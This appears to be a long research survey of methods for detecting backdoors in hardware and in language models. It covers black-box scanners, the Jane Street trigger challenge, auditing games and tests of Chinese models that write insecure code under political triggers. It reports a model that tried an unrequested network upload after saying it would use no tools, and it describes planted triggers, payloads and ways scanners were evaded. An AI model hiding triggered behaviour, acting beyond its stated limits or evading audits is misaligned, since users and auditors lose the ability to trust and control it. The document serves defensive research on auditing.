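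Detectors that learn from examples usually depend on Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with Trojans. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) counts 96 designs in the collection, with only a few examples of each broad class of Trojan. In *The Seeker's Dilemma*, Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues (2024) object that nearly every benchmark circuit contains a Trojan, and that the accompanying files state where it is and what it does. Developers can therefore tune a detector until it finds the known Trojans, but a real inspector doesn't know whether a circuit contains one.

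Sarihi and colleagues built a benchmark of eight ISCAS circuits, with and without Trojans, and rewrote each circuit in 18 ways that left its function unchanged. They tested HW2VEC, a neural network they had trained on 26 Trojan circuits and 11 clean ones, mostly from Trust-Hub. It found nearly all the Trojans in the original circuits, but between 0% and 80% of those in the rewritten ones, depending on the circuit and the rewriting. When they added 16 clean circuits to the training examples, that range fell to between 0% and 20%, but false alarms also fell. The network apparently favored whichever label was more common in training. Rewriting a circuit does not affect detectors that compare its outputs with a golden reference. These detectors also raise no false alarms, but they can only be used when a golden reference is available.

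Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, examined a problem with how Trust-Hub circuits are split into training and test data. Trust-Hub often contains several versions of one host circuit that differ mainly in the Trojan, so a detector trained on some versions and tested on others can score well because it has already seen the host. In the four families with more than one version, all but two of 46,628 harmless gates shared a name with a gate in another version.

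They trained the same detectors on 16 circuits from five families and changed only how they divided the data. The scores below are for a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. F1 combines the share of Trojan gates found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the detector had not seen in training | Trojan gates found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
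| The individual gates being tested | 85.4% | 0.914 |
| The circuit being tested | 57.4% | 0.636 |
| Any version of the host circuit | 39.1% | 0.460 |

A second method based on decision trees lost about as much. The score fell in all five families, but Xiao and colleagues stress that five are too few to say how large the drop would be elsewhere. A company checking a newly purchased block is in the situation of the last row, because its detector has never seen the host circuit.

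Blind tests would answer some of these objections. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues listed blind testing as future work when they presented MERO in 2009. Fifteen years later, Sarihi and colleagues proposed that research groups build their own sets of circuits and score each other's detectors every month. Each group would not reveal for three years which of its circuits contain Trojans.

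## Experiments with scanners that only query a language model

Chip testers can work backwards from a circuit's design to inputs that activate a rare trigger. An auditor who can only query a language model has no design to work from, so most published scanners look for a side effect of planting a backdoor instead of searching for the trigger. The side effect, such as a reply that the model completes too predictably, shows up even without the trigger. This approach works only if backdoored models have the side effect and clean models don't.

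### Searching for the planted reply

Older scanners were built for models that assign one of a few labels. They try each label in turn and search for a short text that makes the model assign it. A language model's payload can be any text, so a scanner can't try every possible payload. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^31 possible seven-token replies.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. This works because a language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including the earlier tokens of the reply. Suppose every poisoned example ends with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", as in one of the paper's tests. The model learns that the trigger leads to this reply, and also that "We have kidnapped" leads to "you", because it has seen those words only in this reply. If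 an auditor supplies the first few words, the model will therefore tend to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues prove an approximate bound for this effect. Let ρ be the share of training examples that are poisoned, m the number of tokens in a reply and V the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability of the whole planted reply when the trigger is present, and β the average probability of the correct reply to a clean example. Once the auditor has supplied the first t − 1 tokens of the planted reply, the average probability of the next one is at least about

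ρα^(2t/m) / (ρα^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ρ)(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)).

The second term in the denominator accounts for clean replies that happen to start the same way. It is tiny because V is large, so ρ nearly cancels out and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ten tokens and only 1% of the data poisoned, every token after the first has a probability of at least 0.78. The proof assumes that the planted reply never occurs in clean data and that the model is about equally sure of each token. If the first assumption fails, the real probabilities can be lower.

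BAIT turns this into a search:

1. Take 20 harmless prompts and append the same candidate token to each.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly dominates, add it to the reply. If the probabilities are widely spread, drop the candidate. In between, try the five most likely tokens and keep the one with the most predictable continuation.
4. Continue for up to 20 tokens and average the probabilities along the way.
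5. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best average is above 0.9.

The kidnapping example shows why the third step looks ahead. After "We", "are" had an average probability of 0.26 across the 20 prompts and "have" had 0.17, although "have" rose to 0.68 with several hundred prompts. But the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

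The evaluation covered 153 models. On a main group of 122 open models, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean one. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters, or on eight models that covered four other ways of planting a backdoor. Its average ROC-AUC on the main group was 0.98. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Five older search methods, which Shen and colleagues adapted to language models, averaged 0.61.

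The remaining three were OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5-turbo. Shen and colleagues had poisoned them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains an existing model further on a smaller data set. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the planted replies exactly, even though OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Three clean models that Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned in the same way scored well below the threshold.

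BAIT needs token probabilities and a great many queries, but not the model's weights. With 20 prompts and 32,000 candidate tokens, the first step alone takes 640,000 predictions. For Google's Gemma, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, it takes over five million. On the researchers' machines, a scan took 13 minutes on average for the main group of models and up to 95 minutes for the larger ones. This would be expensive for a company that pays a provider for every request.

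The method also needs a planted reply that stays the same from prompt to prompt. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that it doesn't apply to backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, because the harmful answer then depends on the request. When Shen and colleagues planted paraphrases of one reply, BAIT missed two models in which the backdoor worked about half the time but caught two in which the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. Another of their attempts to defeat the scanner succeeded when they altered 40% of the training data, but the model then lost a third of its ordinary performance and gave the planted reply to about one in ten prompts that lacked the trigger.

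### The same search on models that write code

In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT on coding models and got very different results. They planted three kinds of insecure code in 84 models and made 18 clean ones. BAIT wrongly flagged 13 of the 18 clean models, including all of those in two of the three groups. Its average F1 score was 0.17. Even when given the correct first token, it recovered the planted code in only 36 of 84 models.

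BAIT's assumption fails for program code in two ways. Clean code is often predictable. For example, a clean model may well list the months after the word "month", whatever the prompt was, and BAIT flags the list as a planted reply. Planted code can also vary in its file and variable names while its structure stays the same, so BAIT may find too little repetition to flag it.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to BAIT. Yan and colleagues were presenting a rival scanner, CodeScan, and they used a final threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.9, which could have added false alarms. However, they chose this value to suit BAIT, and their explanations for BAIT's failures are convincing.

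CodeScan also tries every token in the vocabulary with 20 clean prompts, but it needs only the text of the answers. It compares the structure of the resulting programs and ignores details such as variable names. If many programs share a structure, it uses another language model to check whether that structure contains a particular security flaw. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, recovered the planted code in 81 of them and wrongly flagged two of the 18 clean models. It also flagged six larger poisoned models.

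CodeScan can find only flaws that the auditor names in advance. Each scan had a six-hour limit. Yan and colleagues note that the limit helped BAIT by preventing late false alarms, and it could have helped CodeScan on clean models in the same way.

### Teaching the model a second trigger

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) relies on a different side effect. Language models can learn a pattern from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. The researchers found that a backdoored model learns a new trigger this way much more readily than a clean one.

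The auditor writes a prompt with many normal examples and a few in which a made-up trigger leads to a malicious output. The prompt ends with a new input that contains the made-up trigger. According to Hasan and Hossain, who summarise the method, a clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples, while a backdoored model often follows the few that contain the trigger. The scanner repeats the test and flags the model if the made-up trigger produces the malicious output too often. This takes 10 to 20 queries, compared with BAIT's hundreds of thousands, and needs no token probabilities. Precision, recall and ROC-AUC were close to 1.

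The examples in ICLScan's prompt have to show the right kind of malicious output. An auditor who suspects insecure code can include examples of it, but one with no particular suspicion doesn't know what to include. Hasan and Hossain list this as the method's main limitation, along with payloads that change between inputs. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), the paper on Microsoft's weight-reading scanner, raises the same objection. ICLScan is therefore best suited to checking for a specific payload.

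### Feeding the output back

Hasan and Hossain's own method, self-feeding, does not require guessing the payload. They fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on 2,000 examples each. Of these examples, 1,600 paired a request such as "show my login credentials" with a label naming the type of attack. They then started from 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke, and fed each answer back as the next input for up to ten steps. They used a keyword check to detect the planted labels.

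| Model | Starting prompts that exposed the backdoor | Calculated chance that at least one of 20 prompts does |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 10 of 20 | over 99.9% |
| Mistral | 7 of 20 | over 99.9% |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 of 20 | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 of 20 | 64.2% |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 20 | 64.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 0 of 20 | 0% |

Overall, 23 of 120 attempts (19.2%) succeeded, but self-feeding exposed five of the six backdoors. An auditor needs only one success per model. By the sampling formula, the chance of at least one success with 20 independent prompts is 1 − (1 − π)^20, where π is the success rate per prompt. The last column of the table uses each model's own success rate as π, so it illustrates the argument but can't confirm it, as Hasan and Hossain acknowledge.

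If every model had the average rate of 19.2%, 20 starting prompts would expose a backdoor 98.6% of the time. They actually exposed it in five of six models because the rates differ so much between models. The 20 failures on Gemma-3 rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 14%, so more starting prompts might still have exposed its backdoor.

False alarms add up in the same way. Self-feeding raised two on clean models, for a pooled precision of 92.0% (23 correct alarms out of 25). Both came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, so self-feeding flagged one of the six clean models. That model had mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still exposed the same five backdoors with at most 80 queries per model. But Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off by looking at the results, so it needs a test on new models.

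The biggest reason for doubt is that 80% of the training examples were poisoned. When a model receives its own output as a user's message, it tends to start writing what a user would write. Most user messages in these models' fine-tuning data were triggers, so the models often wrote a trigger and then responded to it. Hasan and Hossain estimate that realistic poisoning affects 1% to 3% of the data, and they warn that self-feeding could work much less well at those rates.

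### Asking the model about itself

An auditor could also ask the model whether it has a backdoor. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in a particular way only when a trigger was present. They asked the models, without the trigger, whether their behaviour depended on some unusual feature of the input. The models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor, in that they said yes more often than comparison models did, but by default they could not state the trigger.

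This is surprising because nothing in the training data described the backdoor, but it is of limited use to the company renting a model. The evidence comes from comparing the model with a similar clean one, which the company doesn't have. A "yes" from a single model could easily be a mistake.

Other researchers ask the model to explain a particular answer. Hasan and Hossain describe a 2025 study by Ge and colleagues in which backdoored models often gave illogical explanations for triggered inputs. In about 17% of these cases, the explanation cited the trigger word as the reason. A detector based on such explanations separated clean from triggered inputs with up to 98.8% accuracy. A similar method, Chain-of-Scrutiny, has the model reason step by step and checks whether the reasoning fits the answer. It caught 79% to 95% of triggered inputs, but its false-alarm rate reached 60% on mathematical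 questions. Both methods need an input that already contains the trigger, so they can only flag triggered inputs at run time.

### Flagging triggered inputs as they arrive

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAT, a run-time flagging method for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, which BAIT can't detect. BEAT needs only the model's text output.

In BEAT, the defender first chooses a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, called the probe, and stores ten sample refusals. When a user's message arrives, the defender appends it to the probe, sends the combined text to the model and collects ten new answers. The model still refuses if the message is ordinary, but starts to comply with the probe if the message contains the trigger. BEAT measures how far the new answers differ in meaning from the stored ones and flags the message if the difference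 is too large. It needs only the first ten tokens of each answer, because a refusal usually comes at the start.

Yi and colleagues planted three types of trigger in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which outsiders can reach only through OpenAI's interface. They also tested five backdoored models that other researchers had released. When they set BEAT's threshold to wrongly flag 5% of untriggered messages, it caught every triggered message in all of these tests. The three older methods they compared it with each caught less than 60% on average.

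BEAT did a little worse when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a word or phrase, perhaps because adding the message to the probe can disturb that structure. The score, calculated like ROC-AUC but for messages instead of models, fell from an average of 99.6% to 93.7%. With three probes it rose to 96.5%. The training data was again heavily poisoned, with 50 of 150 examples containing the trigger. But the score stayed above 99% when Yi and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned examples to ten, although the backdoor then worked less often.

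BEAT depends on refusals, so it wouldn't detect a trigger that makes the model write insecure code or slanted opinions but leaves refusals intact. Other run-time methods also work better on some planted behaviours than on others. *LoRAScan* (2026), which presents a detector that uses a model's internal activity, compared several methods on 12,475 triggered inputs and the same number of clean ones. ConfGuard did well when the planted behaviour was a refusal, because refusals tend to use stock phrases that the model produces with high confidence. It did poorly when the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests or write negative opinions.

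A 5% false-alarm rate would also be a problem in a busy service. If one message in 10,000 contained a trigger, a service handling a million messages a day would catch all 100 triggered messages but also flag about 50,000 harmless ones. A stricter threshold might well do better, but Yi and colleagues tested too few untriggered messages to measure very low false-alarm rates.

### Who planted the backdoors

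Most of these researchers planted the backdoors they then detected. Shen and colleagues made 141 of their 153 models, and the other 12 came from TrojAI, a competition for backdoor scanners. Yan and colleagues made all 108 of theirs, and Hasan and Hossain made all six of theirs. This matters even if nobody cheated, because someone who develops a scanner for backdoors that produce fixed replies will naturally test it on that kind of backdoor. BAIT's results on code show how much can change when another group chooses the payload. Some dependence is unavoidable, since no detector works against every backdoor, but a high score is then little evidence that a scanner will detect other kinds.

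*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) had already warned that the way testers plant a backdoor can determine the result. Detectors that did well on standard benchmarks did much worse when the model was trained on the poisoned data either less or more intensively than usual. So a scanner could score well because the benchmark's backdoors all came from similar training runs.

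Newer evaluations only partly resolve this. Shen and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data from 1% to 10% and the number of passes through the data from one to four, but they pooled the results, which could hide weaknesses at either end. Yan and colleagues tested shares down to about 0.2%, and CodeScan recovered the planted code at every level where the attack worked reliably. In that test, they gave CodeScan the correct first token. Yi and colleagues also tested weaker poisoning, but not stronger. Hasan and Hossain used a single, very aggressive setting.

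Another weakness of these experiments is that they used few clean models. The table shows how many clean models each scanner wrongly flagged, and the highest false-alarm rate compatible with that count at 95% confidence. The BAIT row excludes the TrojAI and OpenAI models.

| Scanner | Clean models wrongly flagged | False-alarm rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT, general models (Shen and colleagues) | 1 of 67 | 7% |
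| BAIT, coding models (Yan and colleagues) | 13 of 18 | 88% |
| CodeScan (Yan and colleagues) | 2 of 18 | 31% |
| Self-feeding (Hasan and Hossain) | 1 of 6 | 58% |

Even these limits depend on the clean models in the test being similar to the ones an auditor will meet. Most of the clean test models were fine-tuned copies of a few base models, so the limits are probably too optimistic.

### What an alarm is worth

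The false-alarm rate matters so much because backdoored models are presumably rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, then 100,000 models include 100 backdoored ones and 99,900 clean ones. A scanner that detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag 90 of the backdoored models and 4,995 of the clean ones. Only 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms would be correct.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because only 2.0% of the alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of clean models. Showing a rate this low with 95% confidence would, by the rule of three, require testing more than 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, about 50 times as many as in the evaluation of BAIT.

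The chance that an alarm is correct depends heavily on the share of models that are backdoored, which nobody knows. If the company has specific reasons to distrust a supplier and puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%, the same alarm is correct two times out of three.

An auditor can also investigate an alarm, because BAIT and CodeScan both return the text that caused it. The auditor can immediately tell a harmless list of months from a command to delete a database. Reading the text helps less when the payload is inconspicuous. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, the planted reply was a refusal to translate, and BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that", which many clean models would also produce.

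A second scanner could also be run. If it had the same error rates as the first and made mistakes independently, a model that both flagged would have a 24% chance of containing a backdoor. If a third such scanner flagged the model too, the chance would be 85%. But scanners that rely on the same side effect will tend to make the same mistakes. BAIT and CodeScan, for example, both look for output that is too consistent across prompts.

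A clean result from the scanner in this example lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500, provided the 90% detection rate applies to the backdoor in question. If the planter used a kind that the scanner can't detect, a clean result doesn't lower the chance.

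## Blind searches for triggers and tests of released models

Scanner developers usually test their methods on backdoors they planted themselves. In early 2026, a public contest gave outsiders backdoored models to search without telling them the payloads. Security companies and government evaluators have also tested released models, where nobody outside the developer knows whether a backdoor exists.

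### The Jane Street challenge

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the backdoors it had planted in four language models. One was a warm-up model with about 7 billion parameters, and the other three were modified copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion. In instructions that saladino93 quotes in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the firm told entrants that each model had "a specific way of prompting it that causes dramatically different behavior", but did not describe the behaviour.

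Entrants could send prompts to the large models and read their activations, the internal values a model computes while producing an answer. They could also download the weights, but each large model was around 600 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary computer. The interface was sometimes slow and had a daily quota. Entrants therefore had more access than the renting company, though many could hardly use all of it.

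About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, and three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model. Nobody fully identified those of the other two large models. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the entrant tushard, takes these figures from an update that Jane Street published after the contest. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, by another entrant, Kruger (2026), puts the number of entrants at about 100.

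The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and the payload was the golden ratio, spelled out in English. The first large model responded to a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes step by step according to fixed rules. Given a board drawn with the letter O and full stops, it went through the cells and wrote out the next board. Jane Street did not disclose the other two triggers when it announced the winners in May.

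zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes an attempt at random prompting in which an automated assistant sent the large models a varied set of prompts to look for anything suspicious. It found nothing interesting. The sampling bound explains this result, because people almost never send a bare grid of Os and full stops, and the trigger's ε is therefore close to zero for a test set of ordinary requests. Even an auditor who thought of the Game of Life could have missed the trigger, since the model replied normally when saladino93 put "Solve this:" above a board or drew the live cells with X instead of O.

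saladino93 tried for about a month to find the triggers from prompts and activations, then gave up on the last day and looked at the weights. Comparing them with the original DeepSeek-V3 brought up fragments of text made of Os and full stops, from which another language model guessed the Game of Life. According to Kruger, Jane Street listed this kind of comparison among the winning approaches. None of these four entrants found the first model's trigger with queries alone.

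The warm-up trigger was easier to hit because it fired more broadly than Jane Street had intended. The model often produced the golden ratio when a prompt only mentioned pi. saladino93 also got it with some requests for the digits of other constants, and with "What are the first 31415 digits banana". So many prompts worked that the exact trigger was harder to recover, and saladino93 believed for a while that they still hadn't found it.

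One method in zxsimon's account needed only token probabilities from the backdoored warm-up model and the clean model that Jane Street had started from. The team built texts from tokens to which the backdoored model gave much higher probability than the clean one did. After about 100 tokens, several of these texts contained the golden ratio, although nobody had supplied the trigger. The team already knew the payload from the weights, so this confirmed it and was not a blind discovery. On the large models, the same method produced encyclopaedia-like text in Hebrew, Korean and German, which gave the team no useful leads.

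### Ordinary sensitivity mistaken for a backdoor

In March 2026, Kruger submitted what he believed were the triggers for all the models. For each large model, he had found a short system prompt (text given to the model before the user's first message) that made it write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. For the first model, the prompt was "Current date: October 2025".

His evidence looked good. He had logged more than 5,000 test prompts over six weeks. The effect was repeatable, and it disappeared when he changed the month or the year. He also had clues from the weights, and a date trigger was plausible because researchers at Anthropic had used one in a well-known experiment. Another entrant congratulated him on completely solving the challenge.

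Jane Street's answers, published on 12 May, contradicted Kruger's on every model. He posted a correction explaining the "I hate you" effect as role-play. DeepSeek-V3 was heavily trained to follow instructions, and a new system prompt can put it into a role in which it complies with more requests. Kruger had seen the Os and full stops in the first model's weights but filtered them out as noise because "October" looked more promising.

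His checks showed that the effect depended on the exact wording, but not that it came from a backdoor, because clean models are also sensitive to exact wording. He needed to run the same prompts on the original DeepSeek-V3 to tell the difference. He had done so for another suspicious behaviour, writing code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and found that the clean model wrote such code too. He describes no such comparison for "I hate you".

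The number of attempts also matters. If one in 500 harmless wording changes reliably turned a refusal into compliance, a search that tried 5,000 such changes would find about ten that worked in a clean model. The most striking of these would pass further testing because its effect is real.

tushard came across an effect that looked even more like a backdoor. The task was to write a function that checks a user's password. With no system prompt, the first large model wrote code that compared hashed passwords, which are scrambled so that a thief can't simply read them. Some short additions made it write code that used readable passwords instead.

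| Text added before the request | Code that the model wrote |
|---|---|
| None | Hashed passwords |
| "Current year: 2025." | Readable passwords |
| "Current year: 2026." | Hashed passwords |
| "Current year 2025." (no colon) | Hashed passwords |
| "Current time: 12:34." | Readable passwords |
| "Hello." | Readable passwords |
| "bananas" | Hashed passwords |

The "Hello." result makes it hard to argue that dates trigger insecure code, although someone who had tried only the years 2025 and 2026 would have seen what looked like a date trigger. This apparent trigger had nothing to do with the official one, and tushard now says that none of the effects in the write-up establishes an intended backdoor. An earlier version, *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, called another prompt "definitely" a trigger for the first model.

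A candidate trigger for the second model failed a different check. When tushard wrapped a request for a haiku in made-up formatting, the model answered in an unusual format if the haiku was about spring, rain or the ocean, but not if it was about autumn or Paris. The same prompt also worked on the first model, so it was very unlikely to be the second model's own trigger.

Jane Street reported other common false positives. When greeted with "hello claude", the models identified as Claude, Anthropic's model, a known quirk of DeepSeek models. Many entrants also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and mistook the resulting odd behaviour for a payload.

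Comparing with a clean model would remove many of these errors, but probably not all. zxsimon's team used the weights to search for strings that made each large model repeat certain words endlessly. They could not find reliable strings of this kind for the original DeepSeek-V3, and a payload proposed for one backdoored model did not work well on another. Yet their answer for the first model, endless repetition of "ODE", does not resemble the Game of Life. They may have found a side effect of the training that planted the backdoor. The team wrote that it had no principled way to tell backdoors from quirks or from artefacts of its own methods.

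In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues think this problem is unavoidable. They point out that a normal model will answer in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" is put in front of a text. This prefix changes the model's behaviour much as a trigger would, and countless other conditions do the same. They conclude that an auditor can't defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal.

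This seems too strong for backdoors that leave traces, since BAIT recovered planted replies without knowing them in advance. But in Hughes and colleagues' own experiments, even knowing the objective was not enough to identify the trigger. They planted triggers that switched off refusals, then tested a list of candidate strings that included 12,000 random tokens. In most of the models, the planted trigger worked well, but so did many other strings, because planting the backdoor had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one model, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the list. An auditor would have learned that something was wrong with these models, but not which string the attacker had chosen.

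### Auditing games

Every model in the Jane Street challenge had a backdoor, so the contest could not measure how often entrants would have wrongly flagged a clean one. Auditing games can include clean models. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which a red team trained two similar models and hid an undesirable behaviour in one of them. A blue team had to identify the altered model and the behaviour. The red team also supplied hints, meant to resemble clues that users of a real product might notice.

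The first of six rounds most closely resembled a classic backdoor. The models classified images, and a small red triangle made the altered ones answer "truck". On ordinary images, the altered and clean models differed in accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average. One of the blue team's methods needed only queries and a clean model for comparison. The team added random noise to images and measured how quickly accuracy fell. This method picked the altered model 58% of the time, or 54% when the team used a hint to concentrate on trucks. Guessing would give 50%. A method that used the weights reached 82% without hints, but couldn't reconstruct the triangle.

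Four rounds used language models.

| Hidden behaviour | Hint | What the blue team found |
|---|---|---|
| Secret instructions to tailor answers to (fake) private data about the user | None needed | The model revealed its instructions, once in full |
| False claims that incurable diseases can be cured | Ask for stories about people with cancer | One model wrote more happy endings |
| Promotion of Tide, a detergent brand | Prompts on relevant subjects | One model invented companies with Tide-themed names |
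| Removal of knowledge about Harry Potter | A strong hint about the subject | One model found the book titles less predictable |

The blue team succeeded without hints only in the first of these rounds, where the hidden behaviour came from written instructions that the team could trick the model into repeating. A backdoor in the weights involves no such instructions. In the medical round, the team noticed the happy endings but did not work out what the model had been trained to do. Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that auditing a language model generally requires some idea of where to look for bad behaviour.

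These were single games with small models, so they give no reliable success rates. They were also easier than a real audit, because the blue team always knew that exactly one of the two models was bad and could look for any difference between them. The renting company has only one model, which may well be clean.

Other audits have looked for hidden behaviour that needs no secret input. In 2025, Anthropic published an audit of a model with a hidden objective, meaning a goal it had learned to pursue. Unlike a trigger, a goal can influence many ordinary conversations, so an auditor may find traces of it without guessing a particular phrase. *AuditBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. A language model acts as the auditor, and it did best with tools that only prompt the target, ahead of tools that examine the target's internal activity.

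That is encouraging for query access, but *How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests a reason for caution. It measured how often models with a planted bias mentioned that bias in their written reasoning before answering. Auditors with only query access tended to do better on models that mentioned it more often (correlation 0.79). Much of these audits' success may therefore depend on the models more or less stating the answer. An auditor loses this help if the provider hides the reasoning, or if the model acts on the bias without mentioning it.

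### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, writes worse code when a prompt mentions subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. This is one of the most detailed public tests of a released model for trigger-like behaviour.

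The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. One version said only that the assistant generates code. Others added a customer, place or group unrelated to the task, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". They sent each of the 6,050 combinations five times, for 30,250 answers per model, and had another language model score the code for security. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

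With no additions to the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that a Western open model in the same test had 16%, so DeepSeek-R1's baseline was not unusually high. For the control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

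The model gave 250 answers under each version of the system prompt (50 tasks, five times each). If the answers were independent, a gap as large as the one for Tibet would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 versions compared with the baseline, chance alone would produce three or four gaps that large on average, so the Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that several sensitive subjects had effects in the same direction, and that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed the same pattern, often more strongly.

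The effect also differs from the Jane Street payloads, which were obvious once they appeared. Like any payload of insecure code, it could be detected only by comparing many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size between two prompts, an auditor needs about 400 answers to each and must already have thought of the right words. CrowdStrike concedes that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, so the researchers in effect had a hint, as the blue team did in the auditing games.

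The researchers also found that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost never did. It often planned the task in detail in its reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. The researchers were running the downloaded weights themselves, with no filter around the model, so the refusal had to come from the model. A customer who saw the same refusal through a provider's interface could not have told whether it came from the model or a separate filter.

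Later tests on other Chinese models raised similar suspicions. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write hackable code when told in the prompt that the code was for a US defence contractor. The model also wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one.

### An attempted upload, and what official tests cover

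In a more alarming case in October 2026, another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to upload a test string to a storage address at Alibaba's cloud service. The AI company Cohere had asked it to write a detection rule, and the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere's sandbox, a closed-off test environment, blocked the connection.

To find out whether this was a backdoor, the security company Check Point replayed the moment before the upload 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The destinations varied, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). One might expect a planted upload to go to the same address each time, so this counts somewhat against a backdoor but doesn't rule one out. Replaying a single conversation shows only how much the model's behaviour varies from that point, not what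 other prompts might set off.

Governments test released models too, but the published evaluations mostly cover things other than planted triggers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has examined several Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's general and hacking abilities, its refusal of dangerous requests and its resistance to hijacking, but includes no search for planted triggers. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking compared that model's capabilities with those of leading US models.

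In hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and the model follows them when it reads the text. As with a backdoor, certain text makes the model act against its user, but nobody needs to have tampered with the model beforehand, and the evaluator can write the attacks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that CAISI found DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, none of the publicly known attacks succeeded. Neither result is strong evidence of whether the model tested responds to a secret phrase.

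A company that rents a model uses whatever version its provider runs, so even a thorough official test might not apply to that version. CAISI tested a copy of GLM-5.2 that it had downloaded and ran on its own servers, and it warns that tests through a provider's interface may give different results.

In November 2026, a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) stated that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Ordinary evaluations can miss a sufficiently rare trigger in any model, whatever its origin, and the statement is not by itself evidence that a particular model has one.

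### Why a difference does not show intent

The DeepSeek-R1 results have led to very different conclusions about its developer. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* describes the company as "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese regulations. CrowdStrike, which produced the data, considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

The researchers stress that they don't know the cause, but they suggest it was accidental. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its model to comply. That training may have given the model negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which could make its code worse when those words appear in a system prompt, even if the task is unrelated to them. Other researchers have observed a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model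 on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere.

Queries can't settle which explanation is right, because they show how a model responds to inputs but not what its developer intended. If one developer planted a bias deliberately and another produced exactly the same bias by accident, the two models would give the same answers with the same probabilities, so no number of queries could tell them apart.

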